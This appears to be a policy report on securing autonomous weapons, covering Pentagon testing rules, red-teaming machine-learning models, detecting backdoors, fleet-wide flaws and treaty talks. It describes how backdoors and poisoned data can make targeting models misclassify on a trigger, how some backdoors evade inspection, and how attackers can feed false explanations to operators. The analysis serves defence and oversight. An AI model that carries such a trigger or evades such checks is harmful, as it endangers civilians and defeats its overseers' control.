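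The choice between these designs depends on which failure would be worse. Renewable permission is better for a weapon that may encounter civilians. Armed forces that want autonomy so that drones can work through heavy jamming will often reject it. They can still set a fixed time limit before launch and have the runtime monitor enforce it without a link. This won't stop an intruder who acts within the time limit, but it prevents a lost drone from searching for targets indefinitely.

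Even with a working link, operators who are used to the software making unexpected but good choices may not recognise a compromise. Vignard gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human" but that turned out to be good.

This effect could be large. Suppose again that the drone is compromised on one mission in 1,000, and that half of compromised drones behave strangely. If one uncompromised drone in 1,000 also behaves strangely, about a third of the strange drones are compromised. If one uncompromised drone in ten behaves strangely, the share falls to one in 201, and an operator who intervened every time would almost always be stopping an uncompromised drone.

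Vignard's concern applies most strongly to software that plans its own actions. A drone with a fixed model and a few programmed rules should surprise its operators less often, although its classifier can still make strange mistakes. Developers can also tell operators which actions are never acceptable, such as leaving the mission area or arming before reaching it. An operator who sees one of these actions has good reason to stop the weapon, even if its software often does unexpected things.

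## Testing against an attacker and deciding whether to field the weapon

A stop command or a runtime monitor is useful only if it works against someone trying to defeat it. Testers have to show that it does before the weapon enters service, and senior officials then decide whether the results are good enough. For American weapons, Directive 3000.09 sets out what both groups should look for.

### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

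The Department of Defense requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. The department sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or consult the operator. It must be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the damage they do.

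The required standard rises with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the weapon, so a good accident record does not justify light security testing.

Developers have to repeat their cyber tests as the design changes, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They also have to show that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the requirements matter as much as the tests. If the requirements don't include coping with delayed video, the drone can pass every test without encountering any. The department's ethical principles for AI have a similar gap, because they call for testing the security of AI within its "explicit, well-defined uses" and an attacker has no reason to stay within those uses.

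Testing continues after the first operational trials. Developers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and they must separately test each new operating state, such as a "hold fire" mode added to the tank-hunting drone. If the new mode changes how the drone moves between states, the department's testing director may order new trials of the whole weapon.

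Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. This helps defenders who discover a flaw, but a newly trained model has no test record of its own, and testers have less time to build one when commanders want the new version sooner.

### Two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

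| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Security | The design includes protection against tampering and cyberattack | Developers have installed the protection, and someone is monitoring changes in data, surroundings and use |
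| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review is the better time to improve security, because developers can still decide which programs share a computer and whether the monitor gets its own sensors. A reviewer at that stage should ask for the map of entry points. At the second review, the most useful documents are probably the red team's report and the list of unrepaired flaws.

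Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships by engaging objects, as opposed to people, in attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise.
- Operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

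These weapons still need testing and a legal review, and their developers are supposed to document why the exemption applies. The exemptions make sense where speed matters, since a missile defence system without automation may be useless, but they are less reassuring for security. A Patriot battery would probably qualify under the second exemption, and supervised Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The first exemption depends on how the owners intend to use the weapon, which is a poor guide to what it could do after a break-in.

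The directive does not cover targeting aids, because they are not weapons. Software that wrongly adds a bus to an analyst's list of possible tanks may have to meet other requirements, but these three officials do not review it.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. The department does not say how much retraining counts as a substantial difference. A developer who replaces half the training images could argue that the algorithm is the same, even though the new model may contain a backdoor that the old one lacked.

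In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The separate testing requirements still apply after a waiver, but in practice senior officials lose the review at which they would check whether the testing took place.

The current text replaced a 2012 version in January 2023, and its definitions are now in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update rather than an overhaul. Tan describes the disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, exposed by the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

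The dispute affects security because the definitions determine who examines a weapon. An American drone that worked like the borderline one in Zaporizhzhia would need approval from three senior officials, twice, unless it was judged semi-autonomous.

### What 3,000 successful trials prove

Suppose testers send the drone on 3,000 trial missions and it never attacks the wrong object. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have happened yet. If the drone fails on a share p of missions, independently each time, then

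chance of no failure in n missions = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon fails in 0.1 per cent of missions, the chance that it completes 3,000 missions without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that record even less likely. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 missions can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 missions without a failure, and to show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million. A single failure in the original 3,000 missions would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

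The limit may also be less reassuring than it sounds, since a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about five attacks on the wrong object in 5,000 missions.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble actual use and are independent of one another. If testers fly 100 missions at each of 30 sites, and whether the drone fails depends mainly on the site, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. With 30, the upper limit is about 10 per cent. Adding new sites would lower that limit, while flying another 100 missions at each existing site would barely change it. Testing at night, in snow and around unfamiliar vehicles would also help if the drone is likely to encounter those conditions in war.

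Testers could not realistically run enough ordinary trials to find a well-hidden backdoor. Suppose its trigger appears by chance in one scene per billion and each mission involves one scene. The chance of meeting the trigger in 3,000 missions is then about three in a million. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting it, testers would need three billion missions, which would take about 5,700 years at one minute each.

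An intruder who knows the trigger can supply it on every mission. If the backdoor then works nine times in ten, as those in the traffic-sign experiment did, the weapon will fail on about 90 per cent of the missions under attack, no matter how well it did in trials.

Simulation makes it practical to run far more trials. At 1,000 scenes a second, three billion scenes would take about 35 days. But a simulation contains only what its designers put into it, so if they did not include the sticker that serves as the trigger, running more scenes will not reveal it.

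Some security tests need only a few trials because the result does not depend on chance. A tester can give the drone a mission file with an invalid signature and check whether it loads. If the file loads even once, the drone has failed, even if thousands of other flights went well. Testers can also delay the video by half a second, disconnect one sensor, or set the confidence threshold below the permitted minimum. A reviewer would learn more about security from a few dozen such tests than from another 3,000 ordinary missions, although the tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try.

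### Red teams for machine learning

A red team's main advantage over an ordinary tester is that it deliberately looks for the worst case. If it can work out how to create a rare scene, it does not have to wait for one to occur. GAO's 2018 review showed how much such teams could find in conventional weapon software, but testing learned software also requires people who know how to attack models.

The Pentagon has few red teams organised to test AI-enabled battlefield systems for vulnerabilities. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian told DARPA that no well-developed capability exists for assessing such systems already in use. He manages a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which aims to build a model red team with the tools and skills to do this.

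According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoned data, adversarial patches and stolen models, but usually in simulations or under conditions much tidier than a battlefield. Nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA, the military's own research agency, concludes that the operational security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown". The absence of attacks on a fielded model therefore doesn't show that it is safe, and an attack that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in a laboratory may not do so in combat.

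SABER's design addresses several weaknesses of earlier experiments. Its ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, and its drone carries colour and thermal cameras. When a prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor was enough, DARPA answered in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors. For a weapon that compares its sensors, this is a fairer test than an experiment on a camera alone.

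The red team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, so DARPA can examine how much access matters. This could help settle the dispute in GAO's review, in which programme staff complained that testers knew more than a real enemy would. If an attack succeeds only with the complete weights, keeping them secret is a real defence. But the complaint is much weaker if the attack works almost as well without them, as RAND's experiment on small photographs suggested.

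Another bidder asked whether a team that knew only offensive hacking could compete. DARPA said it could, because SABER will combine several selected teams into one. Bastian considers such combinations the least explored part of the problem. For the drone, one specialist might break into the camera software while another designs the frame to send from there. If separate teams tested the two halves, the first might report access to an unimportant program and the second an attack with no way to deliver it.

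A red team that finds nothing does not provide a failure rate. There is no equivalent of the 3,000 missions, because attacks are not random samples and the team may lack an idea that an enemy has. Reviewers can still get a rough estimate of what remains by hiring two teams that do not share their results. Suppose one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same. If the second team found four of the first team's ten, it seems to find about 40 per cent of what is there, so

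estimated total = 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so an estimated six remain undiscovered. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easy to find and miss the difficult ones. It is still more informative than a list of 14 flaws, all marked as fixed.

### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

Inspectors who have a model's weights can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. For each label, one method searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. In a clean model, the patch usually has to be large, since it must cover most of the real object, but a backdoor allows a smaller patch to work.

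Suppose a patch needs 2,400 pixels to make the model label every picture a "bus", 2,100 to make it label every picture a "truck", and only 60 to make it label every picture a "tank". These figures are invented, but a gap like that would be a good reason to suspect a hidden trigger for "tank". The patch the search finds may even resemble the trigger, in which case inspectors can check the training pictures for similar patches.

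Inspectors calculate which picture would cause trouble, so they don't have to wait for a one-in-a-billion scene. But the method assumes that the trigger is small and works on most pictures, so it may miss one that is an unusual combination, such as a certain roof colour next to a certain road sign. It can also raise a false alarm, because some small features are legitimate evidence. A gun barrel on a truck, for example, might reasonably make a model more likely to classify the truck as a tank.

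An attacker who knows the inspection method can design a backdoor to evade it, and the single-bit backdoor that Li and colleagues built withstood existing defences of this type. Inspectors also need the weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over, so a buyer should make access to them a condition of the contract. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the file that the inspectors examined, so the drone still has to verify that it is running that file.

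### Whether to field a weapon that nobody can prove secure

A reviewer may therefore have a low measured failure rate, a red team's list of repaired flaws and a clean inspection, and still not know how the weapon would behave under an attack that nobody tried. People who accept this disagree about what to do next.

The Department of Defense would field the weapon if testing has reduced the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level and the weapon can do its job. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where to send the drone and for how long, without approving each target.

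The case for this position is that no weapon with software is provably secure. Pentagon test teams have also broken into weapons that depended on human operators. If unproven security were enough to reject a weapon, armed forces would have to give up most of what they own, and their enemies might not do the same. But officials can't sensibly accept a risk without some idea of its size. Ordinary trials can estimate the risk of accidents, while the risk from an attacker depends on the enemy's skill and on flaws nobody has found. If DARPA is right that these risks are largely unknown, it is hard to say what an official would be accepting on behalf of the people on the bus, who have no part in the decision.

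Amoroso and colleagues argue that the same uncertainty calls for a precautionary approach, with a high bar for human control as long as scientists are unsure how serious the vulnerabilities are. They claim that no patch can rule out adversarial inputs or poisoning, because both exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning. Autonomous weapons may one day match or even outperform conscientious soldiers on average, but they could still make disastrous mistakes when circumstances change or an attacker intervenes, including some that a person would never make. A person should therefore stay involved as a fail-safe.

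Some of their claims are stronger than their evidence. They write that attackers now systematically carry out adversarial attacks in the real world, but their main example is an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to make a stop sign read as a 30 mph limit. The experiment took place on a street, not in a war, which is consistent with DARPA's statement that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. "No patches" is accurate if it means that no complete cure exists. But signed models, careful records of training data and comparisons between sensors can block particular routes of attack, so it does not follow that all deep-learning weapons are equally exposed.

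The more difficult objection is that the operator, who serves as the fail-safe, can catch a mistaken label only with information the attacker has not altered. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that attackers can also target software that only advises people, and that this software may give operators false reasons as well as false labels. In one experiment they cite, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The model still correctly labelled it "truck", but its built-in explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky. An attack that produced a wrong label with a convincing explanation would worry an operator more. Their position is therefore stronger for weapons whose operators have an independent view of the target than for those whose operators only press a button to approve a computer's recommendation.

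Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, urges governments to adopt "a treaty banning killer robots". Its objections do not depend mainly on hacking. Many opponents of autonomous weapons, as Amoroso and colleagues note, think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide who lives and dies, and better security would not answer that objection.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is part of government discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful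 attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals or armed groups would acquire or modify these weapons.

For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It would exclude, for example, a bus that soldiers used for a time. The bus may have been a lawful target then, but it could be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

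These limits would also improve security somewhat, by removing the easy attacks on banned classes of target. If a drone's model has been trained to recognize only tanks and radars, an intruder gains nothing by adding "person" or "bus" to the list of permitted targets. The intruder could still make the model classify a bus as a tank, or send the drone after tanks parked in a town.

The three positions overlap on defences against incoming missiles. The Pentagon exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior reviews, Amoroso and colleagues report that such systems are not considered problematic, and the ICRC lists missiles as acceptable targets. The positions differ mainly on weapons that search for targets, especially human ones.

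Different evidence would also persuade each side. If SABER's red team repeatedly took over well-defended systems, the Pentagon would have a reason, by its own standards, to withhold approval. If operators approved nearly everything a compromised screen showed them, the argument for a human fail-safe would weaken most. Neither result, nor proof that the software was secure, would change the mind of someone who objects to machines killing people at all.

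### What governments have agreed

International wording on cybersecurity already exists, but it is modest. In November 2019, governments endorsed a set of guiding principles on autonomous weapons, recorded in the *Final report* (2019) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. One principle states that countries developing or acquiring new weapons of this kind should consider "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cybersecurity against hacking or data spoofing)", along with physical security and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. Another calls for risk assessment and mitigation throughout design, development, testing and deployment.

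"Should be considered" is a low standard, because a government could consider encryption, decide it costs too much, and still have followed the principle. But the wording covers both break-ins and outside deception, and countries that disagree about much else accepted it.

Later drafts covered control in more detail but were less explicit about security. The December draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), does not mention cybersecurity. It would prohibit using a weapon unless people can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Under the draft, countries should also test weapons in realistic simulations, confine them to a defined area, and ensure that someone can deactivate them in time or that they can disable themselves.

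Several of these measures would limit the damage from a break-in, but they were evidently written with malfunctions in mind. One clause requires that the weapon be unable to change its mission settings significantly "without human intervention". If an intruder moved the permitted area to another town, that would count as human intervention, so the clause as written would not cover the most obvious attack. Requiring intervention by an authorised person would close this gap.

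The prohibition on unpredictable effects is harder to apply because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, a weapon may be predictable and explainable until someone attacks it, and then abruptly stop being either. If governments judge predictability only in normal conditions, a weapon with an unsigned target list could pass, but no weapon could pass if they have to consider every conceivable attack. A workable rule would probably require the weapon to stay within its limits under attacks that its owners could reasonably expect, which is close to the Pentagon's phrase about realistic countermeasures.

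The expert group held the last session of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed one paragraph, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward. A further United Nations (2026) transcript records that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

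The CCW's members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the result. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. The convention's 128 countries decide by consensus, so a few opponents could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

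Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two counts measure slightly different things, so the difference does not show that 28 countries changed their minds.

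The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, because the mandate now goes beyond further discussion and refers to an instrument, but national authorities will use their own standards for at least two more years to decide whether a weapon is secure enough to field.

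A binding text would also need a way to check compliance. Amoroso and colleagues note that inspectors cannot see from outside whether a person controls a weapon, and that its owners could change the software after an inspection. They favour a "glass box" proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Each weapon would automatically record what its operators did in every engagement and store this record securely. An international body could ask for the records if it had evidence of illegal autonomous use.

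Security investigators could also use such records to check whether the weapon attacked the target its operator had approved. But both the owner and an intruder might have reason to falsify them. The recorder would need its own protected computer and signing key, and it would have to survive the explosion or send its data out before impact. A small drone that flies without a radio link could not send the data, so its recorder would have to survive.

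## Responding when a whole fleet shares the flaw

A software flaw found in one tank-hunting drone is in every drone with the same software. Motors and batteries from one production line wear out at different times, but the programs and model weights are exact copies. Older weapons also share software flaws, but Vignard warns that a shared flaw in an autonomous weapon may go unnoticed for longer, because operators are further from the weapon and interact with it less.

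### One failure or a thousand

Suppose an army has 1,000 of these drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a wrong object in any given month. If the drones fail independently, then

expected number of failures = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Now suppose instead that the drones have no faults of their own but share one flaw, and that each month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an enemy exploits it on all of them. The expected number is still one, but the possible outcomes are very different:

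| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that one to nine fail | 63% | 0 |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000, and then all 1,000 fail |

The fleet with the shared flaw has a 94 per cent chance of going five years without a failure, while the other fleet would have about 60 failures in that time. A clean service record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has no shared flaw.

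Real fleets fall between these extremes. Some drones will be in storage or running older software, and an enemy who has to place a physical trigger near each target can reach only a few drones. But the enemy can choose the timing, and would gain most by attacking on the day the army launches the most drones.

### Preserving the evidence

Suppose one drone attacks a bus and nobody knows why. Commanders can stop launching the others for a few hours while investigators secure the wreckage, the mission file, the logs from the ground station and update server, and other drones that received the same files. If any of those drones are still switched on, technicians should copy their memory before cutting the power.

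Records of normal operation also help, because investigators need a baseline to compare the failure with. The Department of Defense requires its testing director to set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and it wants data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

The army will probably want to reinstall clean software on every drone straight away, which would overwrite the traces of an intruder. *Implications of Adversarial AI on strategic stability* (RAND Europe, 2026) recommends both reviewing where an attack came from and restoring function rapidly. An army can do both if it sets some drones aside, untouched, before it reinstalls the software on the rest.

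The number of drones investigators need to keep depends on how many the intruder altered. In a fleet of 1,000, a random sample of 60 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one altered drone if the intruder altered 50, but only about a 27 per cent chance if the intruder altered five. Investigators should therefore also keep drones that shared a ground station or a maintenance crew with the one that failed.

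### Separating an attack from a malfunction

Drones that run the same software can all fail at the same moment because of an ordinary bug, for example when their clocks reach a date that the programmers forgot to allow for. Simultaneous failures therefore suggest a common cause, but not necessarily a hostile one. A file without a valid signature or a login that nobody can explain would be better evidence of an attack.

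Strange behaviour can be just as misleading. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints Katrina Manson's account, from her book *Project Maven*, of a US Navy drone boat test in June 2025. One boat was being towed with its autonomous mode supposedly off when it suddenly sped away. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was tied to another boat. It swerved from side to side, capsized the towboat, then headed back towards it while the captain was in the water. Another crew pulled out the captain, who was not seriously injured. The Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard for help, according to the AI Incident Database.

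The safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the lock on autonomous mode, though anyone watching could have taken the accident for a hostile takeover. Jeans, reporting for Reuters that August, cites a source who blamed human error and software failures for both this accident and a July collision between two drone boats. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

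The investigation's explanation still left a security problem, because an intruder who could send the same command would have got the same result. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands, which should also hinder an intruder. They also made the boats display their operating mode more prominently. Investigators who attribute a failure to human error should still check whether an enemy could cause the same failure on purpose.

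### Deciding whether to ground the fleet

Commanders usually don't yet know the cause when they have to decide whether to ground the fleet. Each launch in the meantime gives the enemy another chance to use the flaw, perhaps to hit another bus. But if the fault is isolated, grounding the fleet takes 1,000 working drones out of service, and troops who rely on them may die. Vignard expects that a successful attack would cause a "debilitating loss of trust", and that a whole class of weapons might stay grounded while investigators looked for the cause.

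A rough rule is to ground the fleet if

chance that an enemy is exploiting a shared flaw × daily harm from flying with it > daily harm from not flying

Suppose that flying the fleet would lead to 20 deaths a day if an enemy is exploiting the flaw, and that grounding it would lead to one death a day either way. Grounding is then the better choice if the chance of exploitation is above 1 in 20. For a fleet that shoots down incoming missiles, grounding might lead to ten deaths a day, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 2.

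These figures are invented, and the rule counts every life equally. Commanders may be tempted to give more weight to their own troops than to the passengers on a bus. The rule also leaves out what an investigation can achieve while the fleet is grounded. In the first example, grounding the fleet for three days leads to three deaths. That may be justified even below the threshold if investigators are likely to find the cause by then.

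Commanders have options between flying every drone and grounding them all. They can keep the drones away from towns, ground only those that one particular ground station prepared, or switch to drones with different software. Jeans reports that after the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and L3Harris stands behind its product. Anduril had also made autonomy software for the same type of boat, so the Navy did not depend on a single supplier.

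### Repairing, retesting and returning to service

How long a fleet stays grounded depends largely on what needs repair. Technicians can correct a wrong entry in the list of permitted targets within minutes, but developers may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch. The retrained model also needs its own tests, and repeating the 3,000 trial missions from the earlier example would take 60 days at 50 missions a day.

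Testers should first reproduce the original failure on an unrepaired drone. Otherwise, if a repaired drone passes the same test, they won't know whether the repair is the reason. Once they have reproduced the failure, they should repeat the attack on a repaired drone, try variations of it, and rerun the earlier safety tests in case the repair has broken something else.

The army also has to know which version each drone is running. If the repair reaches 97 per cent of a fleet of 1,000, 30 drones still have the flaw. Once the army has identified the repaired drones, commanders can return them to service in stages, starting where there are few civilians.

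### Different software for different drones

To avoid exposing all 1,000 drones to the same flaw, the army could order four versions of the software from separate teams and install each on 250 drones. Suppose that each version has its own flaw, which an enemy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting in any month:

| | One version | Four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 1 | 1 |
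| Chance of at least one successful attack | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Drones affected by each attack | 1,000 | 250 |

Whether four software versions are better than one depends on what the army fears most. A country that relies on the drones for its defence might survive losing 250 but not all 1,000. But if 250 drones attacking the wrong targets would already be a catastrophe, having four versions makes a catastrophe about four times as likely.

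The benefit also shrinks if the versions share code. If half the risk comes from a library that all four use, the monthly chance of losing the whole fleet falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

Different versions are also harder to combine. Vignard warns that systems from different suppliers may interact in unforeseen ways and even cause friendly fire, and that testing them together is difficult, slow and expensive. Four versions make six pairs to test, and ten make 45. Maintenance also gets harder, because every change to the messages drones exchange requires work from every team.

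As a reasonable compromise, developers could vary the parts they cannot prove correct, such as the model, and share small parts they can prove correct, such as the runtime monitor. Even then, one wrong assumption in the proof would affect every drone.

### Fast repairs and the update channel

Directive 3000.09 requires rapid reprogramming but does not set a deadline. Faster is better when 1,000 drones share a flaw. However, attackers who gain control of an update channel that can repair the whole fleet overnight can use it to corrupt the fleet just as quickly.

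Hackers attacked a channel of this kind in July 2025. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* describes how they broke into the servers that distribute "1001", Russian software for converting consumer drones to military use. Its developers claim that about 200,000 drones had received it by March 2025. Service centres install it from laptops that get updates from a remote server. The hackers displayed false messages on the laptops and then disabled the system.

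The developers said nobody had compromised the software itself, but they advised operators to disconnect the laptops as a precaution. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert, noted that without working laptops nobody could install the software on drones. According to an analysis on a Tufts University site, the developers updated the software regularly, reaching version 53, and users could not remove it after installing it. If an update had been malicious, users would have had no easy way to restore the manufacturer's software.

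These were converted consumer drones, not autonomous weapons, and the developers had an obvious interest in calling their software safe. There is no public evidence that the hackers changed how any drone behaved. But the case shows that attackers target update channels, and that suspicion of tampering alone can interrupt repairs.

An army can make it harder to attack a fleet through its software updates by requiring two signatures on each update, from organisations that keep their keys separately. It can also release updates in stages, such as to ten drones, then 100, then the rest. If a bad update causes visible trouble on one mission in ten, ten missions have a 65 per cent chance of revealing it, and 100 almost certainly will. Staging is less useful against an intruder, whose code can stay inactive until every drone has it. Staging also leaves most of the fleet with the old flaw while the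 first drones try the update.

Owners need a way to undo a bad update, too. Drones that reject older version numbers, to stop intruders from reinstalling known flaws, will also reject an emergency return to the last good version. Developers can solve this by signing that version again under a higher version number.

### Weapons that are out of contact

A small drone may fly for less than an hour, so an order to ground the fleet takes effect almost at once. A weapon that patrols for months is much harder to stop. Vignard quotes a DARPA estimate that serious flaws in ordinary software last ten months on average before someone finds and fixes them, so a weapon on a six-month patrol could easily carry such a flaw the whole time.

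In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines could make patrols much longer by staying at sea for years. But nobody would be on board to make a judgement call in a crisis, which is especially concerning if the submarines carry nuclear weapons.

Suppose a navy has 200 uncrewed vessels that each contact base every 30 days, on dates spread evenly over the month. A repair ready today would reach about a third of the vessels within ten days and the last after 30. More frequent contact would deliver the repair sooner, but each transmission might reveal a vessel's position.

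The navy could instead use renewable permission, as described earlier for drones, and broadcast a short signed message every day confirming that a software version is still approved. The vessels would only have to listen, so they would not reveal their positions, and any that had heard no confirmation for 14 days would stop attacking. When engineers discovered a flaw, the navy would stop the broadcasts, and every vessel whose safeguard still worked would stop attacking within 14 days. Jamming could still have the same effect, and an enemy who stole the signing key could keep a flawed version in use.

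Recalling a vessel does not remove an intruder from its systems, so it may still be compromised when it arrives. Crews should disable its weapons, or confirm that they are disabled, before it comes near a harbour.

### When a compromised drone hits another country's troops

If the altered drone kills a neighbouring country's soldiers instead of bus passengers, that country's government has to decide whether the drone's owner meant to attack. RAND Europe lists the difficulty of telling an attack on AI from a malfunction as one of four ways that manipulating AI could harm strategic stability, where neither side feels pressure to strike first. Weapons that look vulnerable might also deter enemies less, and attackers might gain an advantage because AI is easier to attack than to defend. If these techniques spread to non-state groups, the culprit would be harder to identify.

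A denial from the drone's owner would not help much, since a government that had ordered the attack might also blame hackers. Grounding the fleet would be more convincing, because a government planning further attacks would be unlikely to disarm itself. That is another reason to ground the fleet early, although doing so leaves the owner weaker if the neighbour retaliates anyway.

RAND Europe's study does not show how often such confusion would lead to war. Supported by the British foreign ministry, it drew on published evidence, an expert workshop, interviews and five imagined attacks. It did not examine a real case in which someone mistook a manipulated weapon for a deliberate attack, and according to the study, the threat to stability may come only in the longer term.

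The most direct evidence comes from two survey experiments with American national security experts, reported in *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022). The experts considered a fatal accident more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. This suggests that persuading the neighbour that its soldiers died by accident might not be enough to prevent retaliation. But the accident was hypothetical, so the experts' answers do not show whether they would recognise a real accident as an accident, or whether they would retaliate.

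Other research suggests that people readily suspect an accident when machines are involved. In a survey experiment in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake was over 13 percentage points higher when the Russian nuclear threat was automated. The survey asked the public about nuclear weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about how a government would respond to a stray drone.

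Time pressure could make misjudgement more likely. Vignard describes a possible "flash conflict", in which the two sides' automated systems react to each other before people can intervene, and warns that an attacker might start one deliberately. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, argues that military AI outside nuclear weapons may also leave leaders less time to decide, and that recommendations from opaque software can push them towards acting. In experiments by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, however, experts were less willing to take military action if AI had analysed the intelligence than if people had. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

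Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green conclude in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that military accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. This is good evidence that governments can show restraint, though usually nobody had designed the accidents to provoke them. Even 30 such accidents without escalation would be compatible with an escalation risk of up to about 10 per cent per accident.

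In the 2026 article, Horowitz says that researchers lack the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability. Many pessimistic arguments assume that governments will act against their own interests, but armed forces generally want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation. Horowitz still sees value in an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning.

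Such an agreement could let the drone's owner quickly contact the neighbour and explain what had happened. The neighbour would probably want to see logs and parts of the software before believing the explanation. The owner might hesitate to hand them over, because they could reveal a flaw that the other 999 drones still have.
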